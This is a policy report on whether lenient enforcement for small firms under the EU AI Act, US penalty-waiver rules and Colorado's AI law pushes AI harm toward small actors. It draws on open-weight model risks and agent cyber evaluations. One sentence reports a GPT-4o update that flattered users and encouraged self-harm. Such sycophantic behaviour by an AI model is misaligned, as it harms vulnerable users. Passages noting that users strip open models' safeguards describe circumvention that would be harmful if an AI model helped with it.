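# Lenient enforcement for small AI deployers and the misuse of open-weight models

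## The question and the terms it needs

Enforcement forbearance is a regulator's choice, or a legal rule, to inspect less, warn before punishing, or reduce or waive penalties for some of those it regulates. Small firms are the usual beneficiaries because they rarely employ compliance staff and can be closed by a fine that a multinational would hardly notice. A day spent inspecting a workshop of five people also protects fewer people than a day spent inspecting a factory of five thousand. Legislators have extended forbearance to artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets lower maximum fines for small firms. The case for forbearance rests partly on the assumption that small organisations do little damage, and cheap, capable AI puts that assumption in doubt.

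The worry can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. Regulators go easier on small actors than on large ones.
2. Small actors can now do serious harm with AI.
3. Harmful activity is moving towards them.
4. Leniency is one cause of that move.

In this report, a small actor is an individual, a small group or a small firm. Many small actors are deployers, people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market.

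Each step needs its own evidence. Risk migration, the shift of harmful activity from closely watched actors to less watched ones, is easy to confuse with a general rise in harm. Suppose large firms cause 80 serious incidents a year and small actors cause 20. If both figures double, total harm has risen but risk has not migrated. If they become 50 and 50, risk has migrated although the total is the same. Showing that leniency caused the shift also requires some idea of what the same small actors would have done under stricter enforcement.

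### The expected penalty

The standard tool for thinking about leniency comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view what deters is the expected penalty, the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty:

expected penalty = *p* × *f*

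Suppose a firm saves €3,000 a year by skipping a safety check the law requires. The regulator catches one such firm in ten each year and fines it €50,000. The expected penalty is 0.10 × €50,000 = €5,000 a year, which is more than the firm saves. Cutting the fine tenfold, to €5,000, lowers the expected penalty to €500, so the firm gains by breaking the rule. Cutting detection tenfold instead, to one firm in a hundred, has the same effect, and doing both lowers the expected penalty to €50. A regulator that quietly stops visiting small firms therefore weakens the rule as much as a parliament that publicly cuts the fine.

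The two cuts are equivalent only for someone indifferent to risk. A person who dreads a ruinous fine will respond more to its size than to its likelihood. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and added that no prominent theory explained why.

They also differ in how easily a government can repair them. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008) gives the fine that makes an offender bear the full harm *h* as *h*/*p*, where *p* is the probability of being caught. If the harm is €5,000 and one offender in ten is caught, the fine is €50,000, as in the example. If one in a hundred is caught, it is €500,000, which a small firm probably does not have. Nobody can collect more than an offender owns, so higher fines can make up for lost detection only up to a limit, which is low for small actors.

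Mistakes weaken deterrence further. If an authority wrongly clears a share *a* of the guilty firms it examines and wrongly fines a share *c* of the innocent ones, Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies a deterrent of (1 − *a* − *c*) × *p* × *f*. With 20% of the guilty cleared and 10% of the innocent fined, the €5,000 falls to €3,500. Hurried investigations of small cases could therefore reduce deterrence even if the number of cases and the level of fines stay the same.

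### Forms of forbearance

Fewer inspections reduce *p*, and lower caps limit *f*. An exemption goes further by removing the duty itself, so the conduct is no longer a violation. The regulator may also lose the registrations and reports it would have used to learn who was doing what. A delay has the same effect until a set date, after which the full penalty applies.

Rules that require a warning first are harder to judge. If the invented firm above faces a fine only when caught again after a warning, its cheapest course is to skip the check until the warning arrives and then comply, which makes its expected penalty zero. But a firm that broke the rule out of ignorance learns what it needed to know from the same warning. Much depends on whether the harm done before the warning can be undone, as when a firm adds a missing notice to its website, or is permanent, as when a medical file leaks.

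Forbearance isn't necessarily a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell show that a well-run authority should tolerate some under-deterrence, because detection costs money and the last few violations it would prevent do little net harm. Very high fines also burden people who are averse to risk, and that burden can outweigh the saving in enforcement costs. A small business owner whose wealth is all in the business may well be risk-averse. Fear of a mistaken fine can also lead honest firms to take excessive precautions.

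Under proportionate enforcement, regulators fit the fine to the harm and to the offender's means, inspect where the danger is greatest, and still make serious violations unprofitable. A €10,000 fine on a firm of six people can be proportionate. No enforcement means that the expected penalty is close to zero, however serious the violation and whatever penalty the law sets.

Low caps on fines carry a particular danger between those two conditions. Sanctions that rise with harm give an offender a reason to choose the lesser offence, which economists call marginal deterrence. If a moderate violation already attracts the maximum fine, a much worse one carries the same fine.

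### Three kinds of small actor

A criminal user is someone who uses AI for something that is already a crime, such as fraud or breaking into computers. AI regulators have little to do with such people, who will never write a risk assessment and so are unaffected by a lower fine for a late one. They respond instead to criminal penalties, weighed against the chance of being caught. Leniency towards small firms could still help criminals indirectly if it covers the small hosts and sellers who supply them.

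A firm can also be harmful by design, meaning its product is itself the harm. The plainest case is a nudification service, a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Such a firm has customers, income and running costs, so it fits the expected-penalty model better than any other small actor. Fewer inspections and lower penalty caps directly increase its profits. A warning has little effect on it, particularly if its owners can close the site and open another. For this kind of firm, leniency is a plausible cause of harm, but only where the regulator could have reached it.

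The careless firm means no harm, but it might install an AI system to sort job applicants or answer patients without testing it, perhaps without knowing that the law requires a test. A lower cap on penalties probably changes its behaviour very little, because a firm that doesn't know about a rule hasn't weighed the penalty for breaking it. Ending inspections may have a larger effect, since small businesses often learn what is expected of them from an inspector's visit.

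Regulators must also decide when to punish carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell compare a sanction for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with a sanction for the spill that may follow. Suppose a careless deployment has a one in fifty chance of causing €1 million of damage. If the authority finds every such deployment, a fine of €20,000 equals the expected harm, and a small firm can pay it. If the authority waits for the accident, the matching fine is €1 million, and the firm goes bankrupt owing most of it. Fining the act therefore suits actors with few assets. But someone has to find the careless deployment before it causes harm, so cutting inspections of small firms removes the sanction that works best on them.

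### Open-weight models

The claim that small actors can now do serious harm rests largely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change on their own machines. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because developers usually don't release the other components. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. The missing components matter less for questions of control than they might seem to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights are the product of a very expensive training process, and that whoever holds them can adapt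 the model to new purposes.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because copies already downloaded keep working after the developer stops distributing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than three million downloads a month.

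Monitoring fails for a similar reason. Users of a closed model send each request to the developer's computers, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model sends the developer nothing. Developers then cannot observe misuse or trace a particular case to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and thousands of such stripped copies circulate freely, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly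 adopted them, according to Özcan and colleagues.

This complicates the claim that leniency causes misuse. Running a model privately lowers the chance of detection without any decision by a regulator. If that chance falls from 10% to 1% because the evidence sits on a private machine, the drop is the same as if the authority had cut its inspections tenfold. Either leniency or private use could therefore explain a rise in misuse by small actors. Only cases in which the actor was visible and the authority held back can distinguish the two.

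Careless firms face a different problem with open models. A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model that another organisation developed, such as a firm that trains it further on its own documents. Tse and colleagues report that such training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless and nobody intends it. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the damage. If the original developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, it helps only those who choose to install it.

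Open-weight models have advantages, especially for small firms. A clinic or law office can keep confidential data on its own premises, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no supplier can withdraw.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest general estimate is that the best open-weight model trails publicly available closed models by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so open-weight models are probably further behind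 the most capable systems.

Other measures give similar results. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that each kind of model can handle. The gap is wider for skills useful in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months using Epoch AI's cyber index.

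A steady gap between open-weight and closed models is still a concern when the frontier advances quickly, because open-weight models advance with it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, reports that the gap in cyber capabilities has stayed broadly the same since July, while freely available models have become more skilled. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

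Not every small actor can run the best open models at home. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest ones take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is a fair objection to the idea that lone individuals can run the newest models at home, but it weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Small actors can also rent a large open model from a hosting company, which, unlike the developer, may be able to see what they do with it.

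### What cheap agents add

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. It does work that a chatbot can only explain to the user, so it makes up for some of the staff that a small actor lacks.

One of AISI's July tests simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about twenty machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19 a run but got less far. On shorter tasks that V4-Pro and the closed model Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results overstate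 what the same agents would achieve against a well-protected company. Recorded attacks are better evidence of how they would perform there.

At such prices a failed attempt costs little, so criminals can try hundreds of targets where the need for skilled labour once limited them to a few. A firm that is harmful by design can run its service with almost no staff. In a careless firm, an agent with access to customer records can repeat one error across thousands of files before anyone checks its work.

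## How the EU AI Act treats small firms

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a short list of practices, places duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" AI systems, and requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Most other uses carry few or no duties.

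The AI Act gave small firms concessions from the start, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, widened them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and recognises two groups, SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) and small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

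### Who counts as a deployer

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. It covers a freelance recruiter who screens candidates with an AI tool and a two-person clinic that uses AI in its work but, at least on the plain wording, not a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home.

That exclusion narrows the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Someone who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they are a deployer and use it to make those images. If any law applies to the teenager, it is probably criminal law. Someone who runs scams for a living is harder to classify, but police will deal with that person either way.

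Providers have no matching exemption. A person who puts an AI system on the market is a provider even if the system is free, so a hobbyist who publishes a nudification tool can break the Act even though the people who use it at home do not. Deployer duties never applied to private individuals, so lenient enforcement of the Act cannot explain much of the harm they do with AI.

### Lighter paperwork, mostly for providers

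The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. SMEs and small mid-caps may submit it on a simplified form. The European Commission must draw up this form, and certification bodies must accept it. The form must still cover every element the Act lists, so it reduces the work of writing up tests more than the work of running them.

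Providers also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting what they sell. Its scale may match the size of the organisation. SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises may also meet certain elements in a simplified way. Before the amendment, only microenterprises, the smallest class of SME, could do this. Providers of every size must still be as rigorous as compliance requires. In principle, the concession lowers the cost of proving that a system is safe but not the standard of safety. Its practical effect will depend largely on the Commission's guidelines about which elements a small provider may simplify.

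SMEs and small mid-caps also get priority access to any regulatory sandbox that the EU's AI Office sets up. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Authorities may not fine a participant under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, though the participant remains liable for damage to others. This leniency gives the regulator a closer view of the firm, unlike a cut in inspections.

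Small deployers gain less from these provisions, because documentation and quality management are providers' duties. A recruitment agency of any size that buys a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system and keep its logs. One duty has become lighter for deployers in general. They used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

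Some deployers of high-risk systems must also assess how the systems will affect people's rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment, which will become an automated tool. From 2 December 2027, these deployers will have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The template could make compliance cheaper for the firms it covers and help the authority see which firms use which systems.

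A smaller change gives authorities less information about some systems on the high-risk list. A provider may conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk. It must still register the system in an EU database, but the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. An authority that wants the reasoning has to request it, which it would do only if something about the system had already drawn its attention.

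### A delay for firms of every size

The amendment's largest concession is a delay that applies to firms of every size. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Legislators gave two reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards were late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A firm that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. Without a standard, a firm has to interpret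 the law itself, which is harder if it has no compliance staff.

Until December 2027, a small employer that rejects applicants with an untested AI system breaks none of the Act's high-risk rules, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. Older products may escape the rules for much longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A provider can therefore release a product in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private users.

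This is forbearance on a large scale, and it could increase harm. However, it is unlikely to cause risk migration, because multinationals benefit from it as much as small firms do.

### Fines under Article 99

Article 99 of the Act is where size matters most. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 99* reproduces the penalty rules as amended. They set three maximum fines, each with a fixed sum and a share of the offender's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

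- for a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7%;
- for breach of most other duties, including those of deployers, €15 million or 3%;
- for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%.

By default, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. For SMEs it is the lower, even when the firm has engaged in a prohibited practice. The 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, but only for the second and third kinds of breach.

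Under Article 99, an SME with an annual turnover of €1 million that sells a prohibited system can be fined at most €70,000. That is 7% of its turnover, and the maximum for an SME is the lower of that amount and €35 million. Without the SME rule, the maximum would be €35 million, or 35 times its annual turnover.

A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million falls under both rules. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million, because the higher figure applies and 7% of its turnover is only €7 million. Its maximum fine for breaching deployer duties is 3% of its turnover, or €3 million, because the lower figure applies. Before the amendment, that maximum was €15 million.

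| Breach | SME, turnover €1 million | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | Larger firm, turnover €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €70,000 | €35 million | €70 million |
| Most other duties | €30,000 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Misleading information | €10,000 | €1 million | €10 million |

The SME in the table and the billion-euro firm face the same maximum fines as a percentage of turnover. The firms with the highest maximum relative to their size are between these two. For the small mid-cap, €35 million is 35% of turnover, and this fixed sum stays above the percentage-based maximum until turnover reaches €500 million.

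The maximum fine also rises sharply when a firm outgrows SME status. A firm with 249 staff and a turnover of €50 million faces at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows enough to lose SME status while its turnover stays the same, the maximum becomes €35 million. The amendment made this increase more gradual for ordinary breaches but not for prohibited practices.

The wording of Article 99 has two odd results. A new company has no turnover for the preceding financial year, so a cap of 7% of turnover, read literally, would protect a prohibited service from any fine during its first year. Authorities will presumably resist that reading, since the same article requires penalties to be effective and dissuasive. The lower cap also applies only to enterprises, so a hobbyist who gives away a prohibited tool and runs no business seems to face the full €35 million maximum in theory,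 500 times the maximum for a company that earns €1 million from the same tool.

### What the caps leave untouched

The caps limit only fines. A market surveillance authority can still order a firm of any size to correct an AI system, stop offering it or withdraw it from the market. For a firm that is harmful by design, losing its only product may cost far more than €70,000. Such an order is less effective if the owners can reopen under another name, and the authority cannot retrieve an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

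Article 99(7) requires an authority deciding on a fine to weigh factors including the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the damage to them, the money the offender gained, and whether it acted intentionally. A small firm that knowingly harmed thousands of people should therefore pay more than one that made a harmless mistake. But these factors can't raise the fine above the cap, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000 however many people it harmed.

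A firm's small size also counts in its favour more than once. It lowers the cap on fines, Article 99(7) lists size among the factors to consider, and member states must take the economic viability of SMEs and small mid-caps into account when they impose penalties.

Firms supervised by the AI Office can also face a daily penalty until they obey an order or answer a binding request. The penalty is limited to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a firm with an annual turnover of €1 million, the limit is about €137 a day, so this penalty is also lower for smaller firms.

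Criminal law applies separately from the AI Act. The European Union's amending regulation states that the new bans on sexual imagery do not prevent prosecution, and victims keep their remedies under national law. The regulation also restates the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct, which applies where an administrative penalty is criminal in nature. If an AI authority first fines a small offender a few thousand euros, the fine could in principle complicate a later, heavier criminal case, so the authority and the prosecutor need to talk early. Data protection law has its own fines, with no reduced maximum for small firms.

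### Who supervises whom

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since the amendment, it has also been the sole supervisor of AI systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The same applies to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and policing. National market surveillance authorities supervise the other AI systems. They check systems already in use and can order changes or impose fines.

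The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Suppose a five-person firm downloads an open-weight model and builds a companion chatbot on it. The model and the chatbot have different providers, so a national authority supervises the firm. If the model's developer had launched the same chatbot, the AI Office would supervise it. Legislators based this division on the type of system, but it leaves the AI Office supervising most large AI companies and national authorities supervising nearly all small ones.

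The AI Office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate in October of about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the level of enforcement.

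Its first steps nevertheless concerned the largest developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. By late November, according to Uuk, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. Thirty-six people are few, but that is roughly one for each company that received a request, and no national authority could come close to that ratio with the small firms in its territory.

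### How ready the national authorities are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, including a single point of contact for the public and other governments. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the Commission's list of contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states in March 2026. A version of the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries as awaiting final adoption.

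A fuller count by the Future of Life Institute on 17 June 2026 was only somewhat better. Each state must have one authority for market surveillance and another to approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Nine states had designated both. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one authority in place, and six had designated neither (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece). Italy was the only one of the EU's five most populous countries to have designated both, while France, Germany, Spain and Poland were among the twelve.

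Germany has since put the Federal Network Agency in charge of market surveillance and complaints, under an implementing law that took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That probably brings the number of states with both authorities to at least ten.

Denmark shows how uncertain such counts are. The institute's June table lists it as ready, under a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, says that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people had no Danish route for complaints. The two accounts may concern different parts of the Act, but designating an authority in law does not guarantee that people have somewhere to complain.

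The law firm CMS gives a much larger figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which also says that every member state has notified its list. The number is so high because AI turns up in products that other inspectors already oversee, from toys to marine equipment. It includes the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies have legal powers over AI in their own fields and can sometimes demand a system's source code, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. The figure is better evidence that the EU has spread responsibility widely than that it supervises AI closely.

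How much of this becomes real supervision will depend on staff and money. The European Commission's *Article 70* obliges member states to give their authorities adequate resources and enough permanent staff. In Germany, TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, welcomed the new law in *KI-MIG* and called for capable market surveillance to be built up quickly. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Board, where national governments coordinate, compared experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices on 18 November. Member states must also report their fines to the Commission each year. If those reports record the size of the offender, they should eventually show how often authorities pursue small firms.

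The European Commission expects complaints to be an essential part of enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file one. Complaints matter more for detecting breaches by small firms than by large ones, because journalists and researchers seldom examine a product with a few hundred users. Where no authority is ready to receive complaints or open cases, a small offender has almost no chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is close to zero, whatever fines Article 99 allows. Delays in setting up national authorities are therefore an unintended form of leniency that benefits small firms much more than large developers, because the AI Office covers many of the large developers' systems.

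### Size, harm and the maximum fine

EU legislators justify leniency for smaller firms on grounds of proportionality. According to the European Union's amending regulation, most companies in the EU are SMEs, and most of those are micro or small. Its preamble describes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", caused partly by delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities, and says that mandatory AI training adds to this burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. It also says that small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative difficulties, and that firms should not face the full rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow SME status. Legislators present the relief as not reducing the level of protection.

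Some critics think the amendment does too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay those requirements. On this view, small firms have more time to comply, but their duties are still too heavy.

The lower cap is easy to defend for careless firms. A maximum fine of thirty-five years' turnover would be useless as a guide to punishment and might persuade honest firms to avoid useful AI. A fine of seven per cent of turnover would hurt many firms without putting them out of business, and it is the same share that the largest companies risk.

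But turnover is a poor measure of potential harm. Turnover limits how many staff a small firm can hire, and the number of staff once limited how many people the firm could hurt. Cheap agents and open-weight models weaken both limits. Turnover doesn't measure wealth either. A start-up with €40 million from investors and €500,000 in sales can still be an SME, and its maximum fine for a prohibited practice would be €35,000.

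A hypothetical nudification service has an annual turnover of €1 million and a profit of €400,000. If an authority caught it every year and always imposed the maximum fine of 7% of turnover, the service would pay €70,000 and keep €330,000. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €7,000. Better detection cannot make the fine alone deter such a firm, because the fine removes the gain only if profit is below 7% of turnover. Deterrence has to come from withdrawal orders and criminal law.

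Whether the cap is too low for careless firms depends on their turnover and on how many cases the authority finds. In the earlier example, a deployment had a one in fifty chance of causing €1 million of damage, and the matching fine was €20,000 if the authority finds every case. A deployer with a turnover of €1 million can be fined up to €30,000 for breaching its duties, which is enough. If the authority finds only half the cases, the matching fine rises to €40,000, which exceeds the cap. For a deployer with a turnover of €200,000, the cap is €6,000, which is too low even if the authority finds every case. The Act therefore relies more on inspection the smaller the firm is, and the delayed national authorities are responsible for inspecting small firms.

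The objection has limits. Nobody can collect €35 million from a company that owns €300,000, so for that company the SME rule cuts the largest collectable fine from €300,000 to €70,000. That reduction is much smaller than the one in the statutory maximum. Also, the ban on nudification systems has applied only since 2 December 2026, and the high-risk duties have not started. Article 99 can't have encouraged breaches of rules that did not yet apply, so it does not explain any growth in nudification services before that date.

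The amendment is less lenient towards small mid-caps than towards SMEs, giving them the lower cap on fines for ordinary breaches but not for prohibited practices. If legislators applied the same rule to SMEs, a clinic that neglected its oversight duties would still risk a fine of no more than 3% of turnover, but a company selling a banned product could face a fine that took all its profit.

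## Penalty waivers, cure periods and size thresholds in the United States and South Korea

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but its federal agencies have reduced penalties for small organisations for decades. In 1996 Congress made this practice a legal requirement through the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act. Section 223 gave every federal agency that regulates small businesses, small local governments or small non-profit organisations one year to adopt a policy for reducing civil penalties and, where appropriate, waiving them.

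### What the 1996 Act asks of agencies

The statute, the U.S. Congress's *P.L. 104-121*, lists six conditions that an agency may attach to relief. The agency may require the firm to correct the violation within a reasonable time or to make a good-faith effort to comply, and it may limit relief to violations found through a government-backed compliance programme. It may also exclude firms that have faced several enforcement actions, violations that involve wilful or criminal conduct, and violations that seriously threaten health, safety or the environment. An agency must set some conditions but may choose which.

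Five years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined eight such policies at five agencies. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (2001) found that no agency had adopted any of them because of the Act, and that most were older than the Act. Three of the policies gave small entities no more relief than large ones. All eight excluded repeat offenders, six excluded serious threats to health, safety or the environment, and only four excluded wilful or criminal conduct.

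The fullest dollar figures came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety and treated firms with up to 250 staff as small. In these four years, every small firm for which an OSHA inspection led to a proposed penalty received a reduction:

| Fiscal year | Inspections of small firms with a proposed penalty | Total reduction | Reduction for size alone |
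|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19,617 | $88.0 million | $72.9 million |
| 1998 | 18,427 | $124.2 million | $101.7 million |
| 1999 | 17,979 | $123.2 million | $101.9 million |
| 2000 | 17,187 | $127.0 million | $104.9 million |

Firm size alone accounted for 82% of the money taken off penalties. OSHA applied the size discount by formula, so an inspector did not have to decide whether a firm deserved it. Firms with 25 or fewer staff got 60% off, those with 26 to 100 got 40%, and those with 101 to 250 got 20%.

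The mine safety regulator was less generous. It gave relief in 38% to 43% of its actions against mines with fewer than 20 workers, and the average reduction in 2000 was about $270. But many of the other fines were already small, because the agency charged a flat $55 for minor violations that the mine promptly fixed, so the share of cases with a reduction is a poor measure of leniency.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waived penalties for businesses with up to 100 staff that reported their own violations. Only 76 facilities did so in 1998 and 1999 combined, and according to EPA all of them qualified for a full waiver. EPA divides a penalty into one part for the gravity of the violation and another for the money the violator saved. If it waived only the first part, a firm that reported itself would be no better off than one that had complied all along. EPA officials told GAO that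 they rarely imposed the second part. The agency still relies on this policy, and EPA (2020) maintained that the policy satisfies section 223 by itself.

These figures cannot be added into a national total, because the communications and immigration regulators kept no figures by size of firm and agencies measured reductions differently. In GAO's example, a violation carries a maximum fine of $3,300, and an agency first proposes $1,300 and finally charges $1,000. One immigration office would have recorded a reduction of $2,300, measured from the maximum, while EPA would have recorded $300, measured from the proposed fine. GAO suggested that Congress ask for yearly data, since the Act had required only one report, in 1998.

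OSHA has since extended its 70% penalty reduction from employers with up to 10 staff to those with up to 25, and added a 15% reduction for fixing a hazard immediately (*QuickTakes*, 2025). The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists reductions of 30% for firms with 26 to 100 workers and 10% for those with 101 to 250. A 70% reduction cuts the expected penalty by the same share, and some small employers are also exempt from routine inspections. The Economic Policy Institute's *OSHA weakens workplace safety penalties for smaller businesses* treats the change as a loss of protection.

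OSHA reduces penalties even for serious violations that an employer commits wilfully, by up to 80% for firms with 20 or fewer employees, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq. Congress had suggested excluding wilful conduct and serious dangers from penalty relief, but OSHA gives its largest size discount to violations that involve both.

### Colorado's lost exemption

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and included an exemption for small deployers. Firms with fewer than 50 full-time staff would not have needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment or website notices, according to the National Law Review. To qualify, a firm could not train the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on certain information about the developer's impact assessment, according to JD Supra. The exemption therefore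 covered only firms that bought a finished product and used it as intended. A firm that trained an open-weight model on its own records would have lost the exemption.

The exemption never took effect, because Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new version has no carve-out for small businesses, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). It also drops risk programmes and impact assessments for everyone, so large firms now get much of the relief that the exemption would have given only to small ones. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirms in *A view from DC* that the duties apply to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

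The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. From 1 January 2027, a deployer whose software materially influences a decision about something such as a job, a loan or a home must tell the person beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase gives a five-person letting agency some room to offer less than a bank. The main exemptions are by sector. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) leaves many healthcare providers to health privacy law, except when they hire staff, and treats insurers that follow the state's insurance rules as compliant.

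Small deployers still benefit from a cure period, during which a firm can correct a violation and avoid penalties. Colorado's attorney general, the only official who can enforce these disclosure duties, must send a notice and wait 60 days if a cure seems possible. The attorney general can skip this step only by showing that a violation was knowing or repeated. A careless firm can therefore wait for a warning without penalty, while one that deliberately hides its software risks an immediate case. The cure rule expires on 1 January 2030.

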